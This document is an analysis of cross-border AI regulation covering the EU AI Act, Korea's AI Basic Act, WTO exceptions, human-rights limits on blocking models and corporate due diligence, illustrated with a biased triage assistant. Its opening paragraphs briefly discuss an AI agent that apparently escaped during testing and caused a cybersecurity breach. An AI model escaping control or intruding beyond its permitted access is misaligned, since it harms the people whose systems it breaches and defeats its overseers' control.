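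The Commission could also rely on its own guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess risks continuously from then on. If a company later sells the escaped model in the EU, or if the agent ran on a model already on sale there, the Commission could argue that the company's risk assessment was defective during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested something similar. This argument is much easier to defend as territorial extension because it ties the duty to a sale in the EU, but it would not help with a model that never reaches the EU market.

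Being covered by the Act brings considerable practical benefits. OpenAI took 29 days after recording the Medicare breach internally to tell the Australian government. Under the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it.

### Can the Commission make it stick?

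The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission wants 38 more staff. The office is small for more than 30 companies, and it will probably depend on the companies' own evidence for some time.

Soares also reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code of practice, that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

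Access to the EU market gives the Commission most of its leverage. In the spring, European institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. A company with European customers has a strong reason to agree, but one that has published a model on a foreign website and earns nothing in Europe has very little reason to. The Commission also cannot collect a fine in that company's home country without the country's help.

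Political pressure can also weaken this leverage. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The EU sometimes gives way even after winning the legal argument, as it did in the aircraft case.

### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases its reach abroad more explicitly on effects, applying to foreign conduct that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It would cover an escaped agent more easily than Article 2 of the EU Act does, provided the victims counted as users or the intrusion affected the market.

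Korean law requires large foreign AI companies with no office in Korea to appoint a domestic agent, who deals with the government on safety duties. The thresholds include annual revenue of one trillion won or a million daily users in Korea. The EU applies no such size test to its representative requirement, so a small foreign developer of a closed model needs a representative in Europe but not an agent in Korea.

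Korea's law is worded more broadly than the EU's, but its sanctions are much smaller. Failing to appoint the agent costs at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A large developer might appoint an agent to stay on good terms with an important market, but the fine alone would not persuade it.

### Convention duties the Act leaves unmet

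The AI convention could enter into force as early as April 2027, but the Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. For up to eight months, the convention would require the EU to ensure risk management and accountability for private triage tools while the relevant chapter of the Act did not yet apply. Other EU law, such as that on medical devices and data protection, would have to cover these obligations in the meantime, which the EU's declaration allows.

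The convention, which has no high-risk list, also covers uses that the Act barely regulates. For example, a foreign chatbot might give worse health advice to people who write in a minority dialect. The Act requires its provider to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, but may require little more unless the underlying model poses systemic risk. A party to the convention would still have to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination.

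The Act's remedies are also weak. Article 14 of the convention calls for a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a patient can ask the hospital to explain the assistant's role in a decision about her. She has no right to an explanation from the developer, and the authority that receives her complaint does not have to rule on it. The Act itself gives her no right to compensation.

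Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* notes that the Act does not apply to foreign public authorities working with the EU under police and judicial co-operation agreements. If a European police force arrests someone based on a match from a foreign force's face-recognition system, the Act does not cover the foreign force. The European force is a public authority, so the convention would cover its own use of the match. The Act also excludes military and national-security systems, for which the convention has broad exceptions too.

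The Act gives almost no protection to people outside the EU. If a French company sells a triage tool only to hospitals in Senegal, it does not place the tool on the EU market, and nobody uses the tool's output in the EU. The company can therefore export a tool that it could not lawfully sell in Lyon.

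## May a state refuse or restrict a foreign model?

A state may refuse or restrict a foreign model if its rule serves an aim such as protecting patients, treats local models the same way and goes no further than the aim requires. Senegal, for example, could run its own tests on the French triage tool and reject it. Trade agreements limit how Senegal may treat the French company, and human-rights treaties limit how far it may restrict its residents' access to foreign software. Both allow sensible conditions but make outright bans harder to defend. In practice, retaliation by the developer's home state may be a bigger obstacle than these legal limits.

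### Conditions a state can set

The table shows how the usual conditions would work for the triage assistant.

| Condition | Service run from abroad (variant A) | Downloaded weights (variant B) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Possible through the hospital's account, but someone must repeat it when the developer changes the model | Possible on the hospital's own copy, which stays the same until someone retrains it |
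| Documentation | The state can make it a condition of sale | The developer may have published little and has no sale to lose |
| Local representative | Gives the regulator someone to contact | Hard to insist on if the developer earns nothing in the country |
| Procurement terms | The developer signs them to win the contract | A local firm that installs the model can sign, but the developer does not |
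| Ban on a use | The hospital must stop | The hospital must stop |

The EU AI Act uses most of these conditions, including the representative. It also bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whoever built the system. Testing requirements and use bans are the most dependable, because the state can enforce them against the hospital. The others work only if the developer wants something from the country, usually revenue.

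### What a public hospital can demand by contract

The AI convention covers public bodies in full, so a city hospital will need the documentation and risk assessments that Articles 14 and 16 call for. The simplest way to get them is to require them in the contract. If the developer doesn't provide them, the hospital can withhold payment without help from the developer's home state.

European buyers already have template contract clauses for AI. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes a non-binding set from March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the clauses largely follow the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A hospital using them today could therefore get by contract many of the safeguards that the Act will not require until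 December 2027. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position and that buyers use it at their own responsibility.

For the triage assistant, the hospital should also ask for notice before every change to the model, permission to share test results with regulators, and the right to end the contract if a test reveals bias.

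Trade law gives public buyers a lot of discretion. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) main rules on equal treatment do not apply when a government buys for its own use. A separate WTO agreement on government procurement binds the EU and the United States but not China. It requires the public bodies it covers to treat suppliers from other parties equally and to avoid specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A demand for evidence that the assistant ranks patients fairly should easily meet these requirements, since it concerns the quality of what the hospital is buying, but a demand that the developer be a local company probably would not.

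Private hospitals do not have to follow public procurement terms, and a small public hospital may lack the bargaining power to get them. To cover every hospital, the state needs a general rule, and that rule has to comply with ordinary trade law.

### Is a model a good or a service?

Trade law treats goods and services differently, and governments have not settled which rules apply to AI models. The European Parliament (2026) describes AI as reshaping EU trade in goods, services and data flows. An X-ray machine with a model inside it is clearly a good. The triage system in variant A looks like a service, because a developer abroad answers the queries. Variant B is harder to classify because the hospital gets a copy of the model that it can keep, as if it had bought a disk, but nothing physical crosses the border.

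Newer trade agreements avoid the problem by using a separate term, "digital product." Global Affairs Canada's text of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, known in the United States as the USMCA, defines the term to include a computer program produced for commercial sale or distribution. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, has a similar definition, with a footnote that leaves open whether digital products are goods or services.

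The label matters because the WTO's rules on goods apply to almost all goods, whereas a state's main obligations on services depend on which sectors it has chosen to open. Many states have opened computer services but not health services. The importing state would argue that software which decides the order of treatment is part of health care, while the developer's government would argue that the company sells software and the hospital provides the care. The second argument seems stronger, so a careful state should assume its rule will need a justification.

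### Gambling, shrimp and seals

The justification works in much the same way for goods and services. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) both allow measures that are necessary to protect public morals or human health. A WTO tribunal goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the measure breaks a trade obligation. If it does not, the state needs no exception.
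2. It asks whether the measure pursues one of the listed aims.
3. It decides whether the measure is necessary. It weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it restricts, and then considers whether a less restrictive alternative would do the job.
4. It examines whether the state applies the measure without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection of its own industry. Lawyers call this requirement the "chapeau", because it comes at the head of the article.

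In the leading case on online services, Antigua and Barbuda, home to many betting websites, challenged American laws against remote gambling. The WTO's judges held that the United States had opened its gambling market by opening "other recreational services", and that a total ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. The United States argued that it needed the laws to prevent money laundering, fraud and gambling by children.

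*United States* (2005), the WTO appeal report, accepted that the three federal laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The lower panel had faulted the United States for not negotiating with Antigua first, but the appeal judges did not regard talks with an uncertain outcome as a real alternative. However, the WTO found that the United States had not shown its laws to be consistent with the chapeau, because an American statute on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets that foreign companies could not. Petrova defends both parts of the ruling in a law-journal article.

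The course materials of the Jean Monnet Program (2016) cover the later rulings on compliance and retaliation in the dispute. The United States did not open its market. Arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, a trivial sum for the American economy, and Washington began withdrawing its commitment on gambling. A large importing state can withstand the consequences of losing such a case, but a small one facing a large home state may not be able to.

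*US-Shrimp* shows how far a state can restrict imported goods because of what happened abroad. Four Asian countries challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing fleets to protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under an exception for conserving natural resources, but found the ban discriminatory because the United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, and had negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. The United States then revised its rules to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version.

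In *EC-Seal Products* (2014), Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on seal fur, meat and oil that exempted products from hunts by indigenous communities. The Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, in this case Europeans' concern for animal welfare. It rejected Canada's proposed alternative, certifying humanely hunted products, because hunts would be too hard to monitor. But the EU lost under the chapeau, partly because nearly all the products of Greenland's Inuit qualified for the exemption while Canada's Inuit had gained little from it.

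The shrimp case helps a state that wants evidence about how a developer trained its model, since the American rule also depended on how shrimp were caught abroad. The state should accept any sound test, not only its own. The seal case gives less support to a ban on triage models, because testing a model is much easier than monitoring a seal hunt.

### Can a regulator ask for the source code?

Some trade agreements forbid states from requiring access to a program's source code as a condition of its sale. Article 19.16 of the USMCA extends this ban to algorithms expressed in the code. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. These terms still applied on 18 October 2026, while the three member countries were reviewing the agreement, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review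 Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

The exception may help only after people have been harmed. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that a regulator may need the code to find grounds for opening an investigation, and that the clause restricts independent audits.

The CPTPP's clause on source code covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It allows companies to agree on access to the code in commercial contracts, and it lets a state require changes to the code so that a program complies with the law. The EU's agreement with Japan has the broadest ban on requiring access. Its specific exceptions concern matters such as competition law and intellectual property, so a regulator checking a medical system would have to rely on the general exceptions for health, safety or public morals.

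These clauses restrict the testing of AI models less than they first appear to. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data, and neither fits the ordinary meaning of "source code". A developer might argue that the weights express an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as a sequence of steps to solve a problem. But that argument would not help it withhold test results or a description of the training data. In the triage example, an inspector in Canada could find the bias by testing the model on matched patients, then use the results to open an investigation and ask for the code.

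The clauses also protect only developers from countries in the same agreement. The United States has no such agreement with the EU and is not in the CPTPP, so an American developer cannot rely on any of these clauses in Europe.

### Bans on forced-labour goods and torture equipment

Two EU laws already make access to the market depend on human rights. The Forced Labour Regulation of 2024, which applies from 14 December 2027, bans products made with forced labour from sale in the EU and from export, wherever they come from. National authorities investigate suspected forced labour in their own countries, and the Commission investigates it outside the EU. The authorities must prove the violation before ordering a company to withdraw the product.

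Since 2006, the EU has regulated trade in torture equipment according to what a product is for. It bans trade in goods that have no practical use except execution or torture, such as electric chairs, and requires a licence to export goods that also have lawful uses, such as portable electric-shock weapons. Because these rules restrict exports as well as imports, they protect people abroad in a way that the AI Act hardly does.

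The triage assistant does not fit either law, because its purpose is lawful and the problem is how it behaves, not the working conditions under which it was made. The forced-labour rules might apply if a subcontractor had coerced workers into labelling the medical notes used to train the model. The Commission would then have to decide whether software counts as a "product" under the regulation. The answer seems clearer for a model inside a medical device than for one that a hospital uses over the internet.

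The torture rules offer a better pattern for AI. A state can ban a system that has no lawful use, and control the harmful uses of a general-purpose model without banning the model. Both laws also cover European companies, which would help the EU satisfy the chapeau.

### The right to receive information from abroad

A ban on a foreign model also affects the people who want to use it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this right only under a clear law, for a recognised aim such as health or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary.

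The European Court of Human Rights applied these conditions to internet blocking in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish court wanted to block one website that it considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The telecommunications authority said the only way to do this was to block all of Google Sites, which hosted the site. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to an unrelated academic website. The Court found a violation because the Turkish judges had not considered a narrower measure and the law did not require them to weigh the effect on other users.

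In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the authorities also blocked a site by accident. They were targeting a website with stories about cannabis, but they blocked its internet address, which Kharitonov's site on electronic publishing shared. The Court ruled against Russia because its law had no safeguards against such accidental blocking. The UN Human Rights Committee's guidance on free expression likewise regards general bans on particular websites or systems as incompatible with the covenant.

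Blocking a general-purpose model, like blocking Google Sites, also cuts off uses unrelated to the reason for the block. If a health ministry blocked a model because it ranked patients unfairly, people who used it to translate letters or learn physics would lose it too. Those users have a right to freedom of speech even if a chatbot has none. The Court does not seem to have decided how far Article 10 protects AI output. Some regulators have already blocked particular AI services, and their orders are easier to defend if they are temporary and respond to a specific breach.

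### Refusing the triage assistant

Suppose the importing state requires every hospital to test a triage assistant with matched patients before using it and after each change. In variant A, the rule probably breaks no trade obligation if it also covers local assistants. If a tribunal disagreed, the state could rely on the health exception. That exception fits better than public morals, although a tribunal would probably also accept preventing ethnic discrimination as a moral aim. The developer's government might propose human review as a less restrictive alternative, but the state could answer that nurses already review the rankings and accept nearly all of them.

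The rule would be hard to defend if the state exempted a triage program built by a local university. That program would pose the same danger to patients, and the exemption would closely resemble the American horse-racing law.

A ban on all foreign triage assistants would very likely fail because it would resemble the zero quota in the gambling case, and testing would be an obvious alternative. The state might reply that the developer can change the model the day after the test, but it could require the developer to keep the tested version unchanged until the hospital has tested the next one. If the developer refused, the state would have a good reason to reject that service.

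The testing rule raises few problems under Article 10. It concerns how a hospital makes decisions and leaves everyone else free to use the model. Patients do not receive information from the assistant in any ordinary sense, and protecting their health is a recognised reason for a restriction.

In variant B, the two bodies of law clearly favour controlling the hospital over controlling the download. Blocking the foreign website that hosts the weights would cut off access to thousands of other models, as in *Yıldırım*, and would hinder researchers who might want to examine this one for bias. It would also leave the hospital's existing copy in place. An order to stop using the assistant for triage would protect the patients better and affect far fewer people.

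### American retaliation against European digital rules

A government that objects to such conditions could complain to the WTO. But the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that loses a case can therefore stall it by appealing. Instead of bringing WTO complaints, the United States has relied on threats of tariffs.

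In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (August 2025), the two sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement did not mention the EU's laws on online platforms, and PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) described this omission as a win for the EU.

The short truce ended in December 2025, when the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French AI developer Mistral among the companies the Trade Representative named. The threat also extended to other countries that adopt an "EU-style strategy", according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025).

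On 31 March 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative sent Congress its annual report on foreign trade barriers (USTR, 2026). Public Citizen found that the report listed the EU AI Act and the AI rules of five other jurisdictions. South Korea has promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital policy, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank that wants Washington to investigate such policies more broadly. South Korea can keep that promise and still test every triage assistant, because the test would apply to Korean companies too.

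The dispute grew in July 2026. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had asked for trade investigations. Two days later, the Commission announced the Google fine, imposed under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. In *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), USTR accused the EU of targeting successful American companies and said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

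On 24 July President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation into EU fines on Google and other tech companies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs over unfair trade practices, and Trump predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Hallam, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, 2026). Three days later the formal steps were still pending (TrendForce, *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU*, 2026). The Commission welcomed talks but wanted to keep its regulatory "autonomy" (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). In August the United States also complained that the EU had not cut its human-rights rules for supply chains far enough (Euronews, *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*, 2026).

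The American position is inconsistent. The day before Trump's announcement, the White House imposed tariffs on more than 60 countries for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal. Washington can still object to the details of a particular AI rule, but it would struggle to argue that human rights have no place in import policy.

American pressure has not stopped the EU from enforcing the AI Act. The Commission sent its requests to AI companies in August and October, after Trump's threat. Most of the American anger was about platform and competition law. Smaller countries have more to fear, because a tariff could cost them far more than they would gain from a triage rule. Their governments might prefer to put their tests into hospital contracts, which are less likely than a new law to appear in the Trade Representative's next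 report.

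## What must companies check under due-diligence rules?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, the main international standard on business and human rights, every company should check whether its activities, products or suppliers harm people's rights. Hospitals that write bias tests into their contracts are already doing part of this, but the foreign developer has its own responsibility to check, whatever its contract with the hospital requires. The Guiding Principles are not law. The EU will turn part of them into law in July 2029, but the new rules will cover non-EU companies only if they earn more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and it is disputed how far the rules cover what customers do with a product.

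### Find, act, track, report

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They restate that states have a duty to protect people, and add a separate responsibility for companies to avoid harming people's rights and to deal with any harm they are involved in. According to the official commentary, companies have this responsibility even where the state fails in its duties or has no suitable law. It therefore applies to AI developers in the same way wherever they are based.

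A company meets the responsibility through human-rights due diligence. Despite the name, this is not the standard by which courts judge a state's efforts to protect people. It is a management process with four parts, which Principle 17 lists and Principles 18 to 21 explain:

1. Find: the company assesses how it affects people's rights, or could affect them, with expert advice and by consulting the people concerned.
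2. Act: it gives someone the authority and the budget to deal with the findings, and changes what it does.
3. Track: it checks whether the changes worked, partly by asking the people affected.
4. Report: it explains publicly how it deals with its effects on people, in formal reports if the risks are severe.

Under due-diligence rules, the developer of a triage model would test it on matched patients before selling it, retrain it if the test showed bias, repeat the test in working hospitals after each update, and publish the results.

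A large developer has thousands of customers and cannot examine every use at once. *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of* (Allison-Hope and Pielemeier, 2025) summarises the criteria for deciding what to examine first: how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Using AI for emergency triage ranks high on all three, because a patient could die while waiting, and that harm cannot be undone.

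### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under Principle 13, what a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own conduct produces the harm | Stop, and provide a remedy | The hospital makes patients wait because it follows rankings that nobody tested |
| Contributing | Its conduct leads to harm together with, or through, someone else's | Stop its part, press the others to stop theirs, and help with a remedy | The developer sells a model for triage without testing it for bias |
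| Directly linked | The harm is connected to its product through a business relationship, but it did not contribute | Press whoever is responsible to stop | The developer publishes a general model with a clear warning against medical use, and the hospital ignores it |

Both companies can be involved in the same harm. The hospital cannot excuse itself by blaming the developer, because it chose the tool and its nurses act on the rankings. In variant A, where the developer runs the service and sells it for triage, the developer would find it hard to deny that it contributes to the harm.

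Variant B is harder because the hospital downloaded the weights, and the developer may never have heard of it. The two arguably still have a business relationship, because the Guiding Principles use that term broadly enough to include any entity directly linked to a company's products, and a licence to use the weights is at least some connection. The developer's position would also change if someone told it about the bias. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank that knows a client is causing continuing harm and does nothing may eventually be contributing to that harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that receives a credible report of ethnic bias should at least publish a warning and correct the next version.

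### Two routes to a foreign developer

The developer's own responsibility under the Guiding Principles applies across borders, which makes it the most direct way to reach a foreign developer. But a patient cannot sue over it, and no regulator can fine a company for neglecting it.

The other route is through the hospital, which has the same responsibility and is also subject to local law. The hospital can write the requirements into its contract with the developer. The patient gains only indirectly, because she is usually not a party to the contract and depends on the hospital to enforce it.

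The UN has done most of its detailed work on this second route. In a 2025 report, its Working Group on business and human rights explained how the Guiding Principles apply to states and companies that buy or use AI without developing it. As Sanchez-Graells points out in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the report takes a broad view of procurement that covers both public and private buyers. Its guidance therefore applies to a private hospital as well as a government ministry. According to the United Nations' *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the Working Group's experts observed that states are increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding laws.

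A report on AI by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights also centres on due diligence. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises the report's criticism that states' own obligations concerning AI have received comparatively little attention.

The EU's AI Act will soon require hospitals that provide public services to carry out the "find" step through a fundamental rights impact assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces this assessment to the human-rights impact assessments that companies were already carrying out. The European Parliament secured the requirement as a compromise, because the Commission's original proposal referred to protecting fundamental rights but did not properly build them into its rules on risk. Mantelero adds that the older assessments need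 adapting for AI and that there is little experience of doing so.

### How much leverage does one hospital have?

The commentary to Principle 19 defines leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company should use the leverage it has, or try to gain some if it has none. If it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that ending it might do.

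One hospital has very little leverage over a large model company. Suppose it pays €200,000 a year to a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion:

€200,000 ÷ €10,000,000,000 = 0.002%

The developer would hardly notice losing the hospital as a customer, and it may refuse to answer the hospital's questions. Okoro and Radeljić note that intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights may prevent customers outside the EU from getting full information from a vendor. A small hospital inside the EU could easily have the same problem until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

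The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still refuse easily. Once nurses have reorganised their work around the assistant, the hospital's threat to leave is much less convincing. If a country's hospitals also negotiate together and all require the same bias test, the developer has to consider the whole national market. A health ministry could organise the joint purchasing.

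In variant B, the hospital has no contract to bargain over, but it can stop most of the harm without leverage because it controls its own copy.

### The OECD's guidance on AI

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries including the United States, has its own standard, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Governments commit to promoting it, but companies follow it voluntarily. The 2023 revision extended due diligence to businesses that "receive, license, buy or use" a company's products and to foreseeable misuse of those products, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*. "Receive" and "license" seem to fit a hospital that downloads open weights for free, so the OECD text addresses variant B more clearly than the Guiding Principles do.

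On 19 February 2026 the OECD published guidance on applying these standards to AI, according to Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. All the OECD's members, 17 partner governments and the EU backed it (*Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses* calls it the first internationally agreed guidance of its kind). It covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The OECD expects them to:

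1. build responsible conduct into their policies and management;
2. identify and assess harm, actual and potential;
3. stop, prevent or reduce it;
4. track the results;
5. communicate what they did;
6. provide a remedy, or co-operate in one, when appropriate.

The last step is the most useful addition for patients. The OECD considers remedies and the involvement of affected people the areas that other AI risk-management frameworks cover least well. A developer could carefully follow a typical technical framework and still have no procedure for a patient who was harmed.

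In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, says it is disappointed that the final guidance does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment, though it still considers the guidance a useful resource. The omission matters because a developer that has never thought about ethnic bias in triage will not learn about it from a list of six steps.

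### Complaining to a national contact point

Every government participating in the OECD Guidelines must run a "national contact point", an office where people or organisations can complain that a company has ignored the Guidelines. The office offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end, but it cannot fine anyone or award compensation.

A British case about spyware shows what a patient could expect. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained that Gamma International, which had a British office, had supplied software that Bahrain used to spy on activists. The UK contact point could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it still found that the company's conduct did not meet the Guidelines on due diligence, and it recommended changes. As in the triage example, the complaint concerned people abroad who were harmed by a customer's use of the software.

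Campaigners have also used the procedure against investors in AI. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples complained to the Swiss contact point about the bank UBS, which held Hikvision shares for its clients. Hikvision is a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, and the complaint concerned the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. The contact point agreed to examine part of the complaint.

The patient could complain about an American developer to the US contact point, though that office has traditionally not ruled on whether a company broke the Guidelines. China does not participate, so she would have to take a complaint about a Chinese developer to a country where the developer does business. Either way, she would need the company's co-operation to get more than a published statement.

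### The French and German laws

France was the first country to require this general kind of due diligence by law. Its 2017 vigilance law covers companies headquartered in France that have, counting their subsidiaries, at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan that maps risks to human rights, checks subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and lets people report risks. Courts can order a company to comply, as a Paris court did in 2023 when it told the postal company La Poste to improve its plan. Victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

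An American developer with a Paris office is far below these numbers, but the law could affect it through a customer. A large French hospital group has to assess its regular suppliers, which would include a company whose triage service it buys every year (variant A) but hardly one whose weights it downloaded once (variant B).

Germany's supply-chain act covers foreign companies more directly. Since 2024 it has applied to any company with a head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there. Few foreign model developers have that many, although Amazon does because of its warehouses. Companies must check their own business and their direct suppliers, and look further up the chain only when they have specific evidence of a violation. A regulator can fine the largest companies up to 2% of annual turnover, but breaking the act does not in itself entitle victims to damages. In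 September 2025 the German cabinet backed a bill to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations.

Neither law was written to address harmful products. The German act covers a product only until delivery to the end customer. French vigilance plans concentrate on subsidiaries and suppliers, and a hospital that misuses a model is neither a subsidiary nor a supplier.

### The EU directive after the cutback

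The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 was meant to give all member states one set of rules. The EU delayed it in 2025 and, before it applied, cut it deeply through *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), adopted in February 2026 mainly to reduce the burden on business.

| | 2024 version | After the 2026 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
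| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion in the EU |
| Start | In stages, from July 2027 | July 2029 for all |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule | Each member state decides |
| Ending a harmful relationship | Required as a last resort | Suspension only |

Member states must write the rules into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. The first public reports will cover financial years starting in 2030.

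#### Which developers are inside?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) covers a non-EU company only if its turnover exceeds €1.5 billion two years in a row. If the company is the ultimate parent of a group, the whole group's turnover counts. Because the test goes back to the year before the last financial year, revenue from 2026 and 2027 will probably decide who is covered at the start.

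The due-diligence rules clearly cover Alphabet, Google's parent. The company had about $102 billion in revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024, so it would fall outside the rules only if the EU accounted for less than 2% of that.

OpenAI is a closer case. Press reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or roughly €11.5 billion:

€1.5 billion ÷ €11.5 billion ≈ 13%

OpenAI was already above the due-diligence threshold in 2025 if more than 13% of its sales were in the EU. At twice its 2025 revenue, about 6.5% would be enough, so it will probably be covered by 2029 if it keeps growing.

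The directive almost certainly does not cover DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that gives away its model weights, or Mistral, a French developer with far fewer than 5,000 employees. A company can also come under the directive by collecting more than €75 million a year in EU royalties from licences, but only if the licences impose a common identity and uniform business methods, as fast-food franchise agreements do. An ordinary licence to use a model does not impose these.

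The directive therefore covers developers based on their sales, not the danger of their models. It may not cover a developer whose free model is downloaded by thousands of hospitals but earns nothing in Europe.

#### Does "chain of activities" include the hospital?

A company must check its own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes everyone who helps to design, make or supply the product or service. Downstream, it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. The hospital does none of these things for the developer, because it uses the assistant for its own patients. On a plain reading, the developer does not have to check what the hospital does with the model.

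During the negotiations, a campaigners' letter published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* named spyware and generative AI among the products whose sellers should have to check how customers use them. According to Allison-Hope and Pielemeier, negotiators narrowed the chain of activities that companies must check as a compromise, to satisfy European manufacturers that feared being held responsible for other companies' conduct.

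Allison-Hope and Pielemeier nevertheless think that the directive covers most harm from the use of technology. They argue that the narrow chain limits only the duty to check business partners, not the duty to check the company's "own operations", which include designing and selling the product. The European Commission's July 2024 questions and answers, *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*, support this view. The Commission expects companies to identify harm from the use of their products when it is linked to their own operations, and to change product design where necessary.

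This is a good argument, even after the 2026 cuts. Article 1 still refers to a company's own operations, and the new definition of "stakeholders" still includes people directly affected by a company's products and services. But the Commission's answers do not bind courts, and they predate the cuts. The phrase "linked to their own operations" is also very open to dispute.

Under this argument, the developer of the triage assistant probably has to check only its own part of the harm. It chose the training data and decided whether to test for bias, so it must examine the fault those decisions produced, but not whether the hospital has trained its nurses to question the rankings. In variant B, even that duty is uncertain, because the developer would have to foresee that someone would use a general model for triage.

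A hospital with a contract is a business partner by definition, so Allison-Hope and Pielemeier's point about consumers does not apply to it. They suggest that individual users are not business partners, so their use may remain linked to the company's operations.

The patient must also rely on a human right that the directive includes. The right to life is on its list and would cover deaths in the queue. If a discriminatory delay injures nobody, she may have to rely on a general clause for other rights in the treaties the directive lists. That clause applies only if a company can abuse the right, the abuse directly harms an interest the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

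#### When the hospital owner is inside

The directive can also reach a developer through a buyer. Most hospitals are too small to be covered, and many public ones are not legally companies. But Fresenius, the German group that owns the Helios hospitals, is well above both thresholds. If Fresenius bought the triage service, the developer would be an upstream partner, because its service would help Fresenius provide health care.

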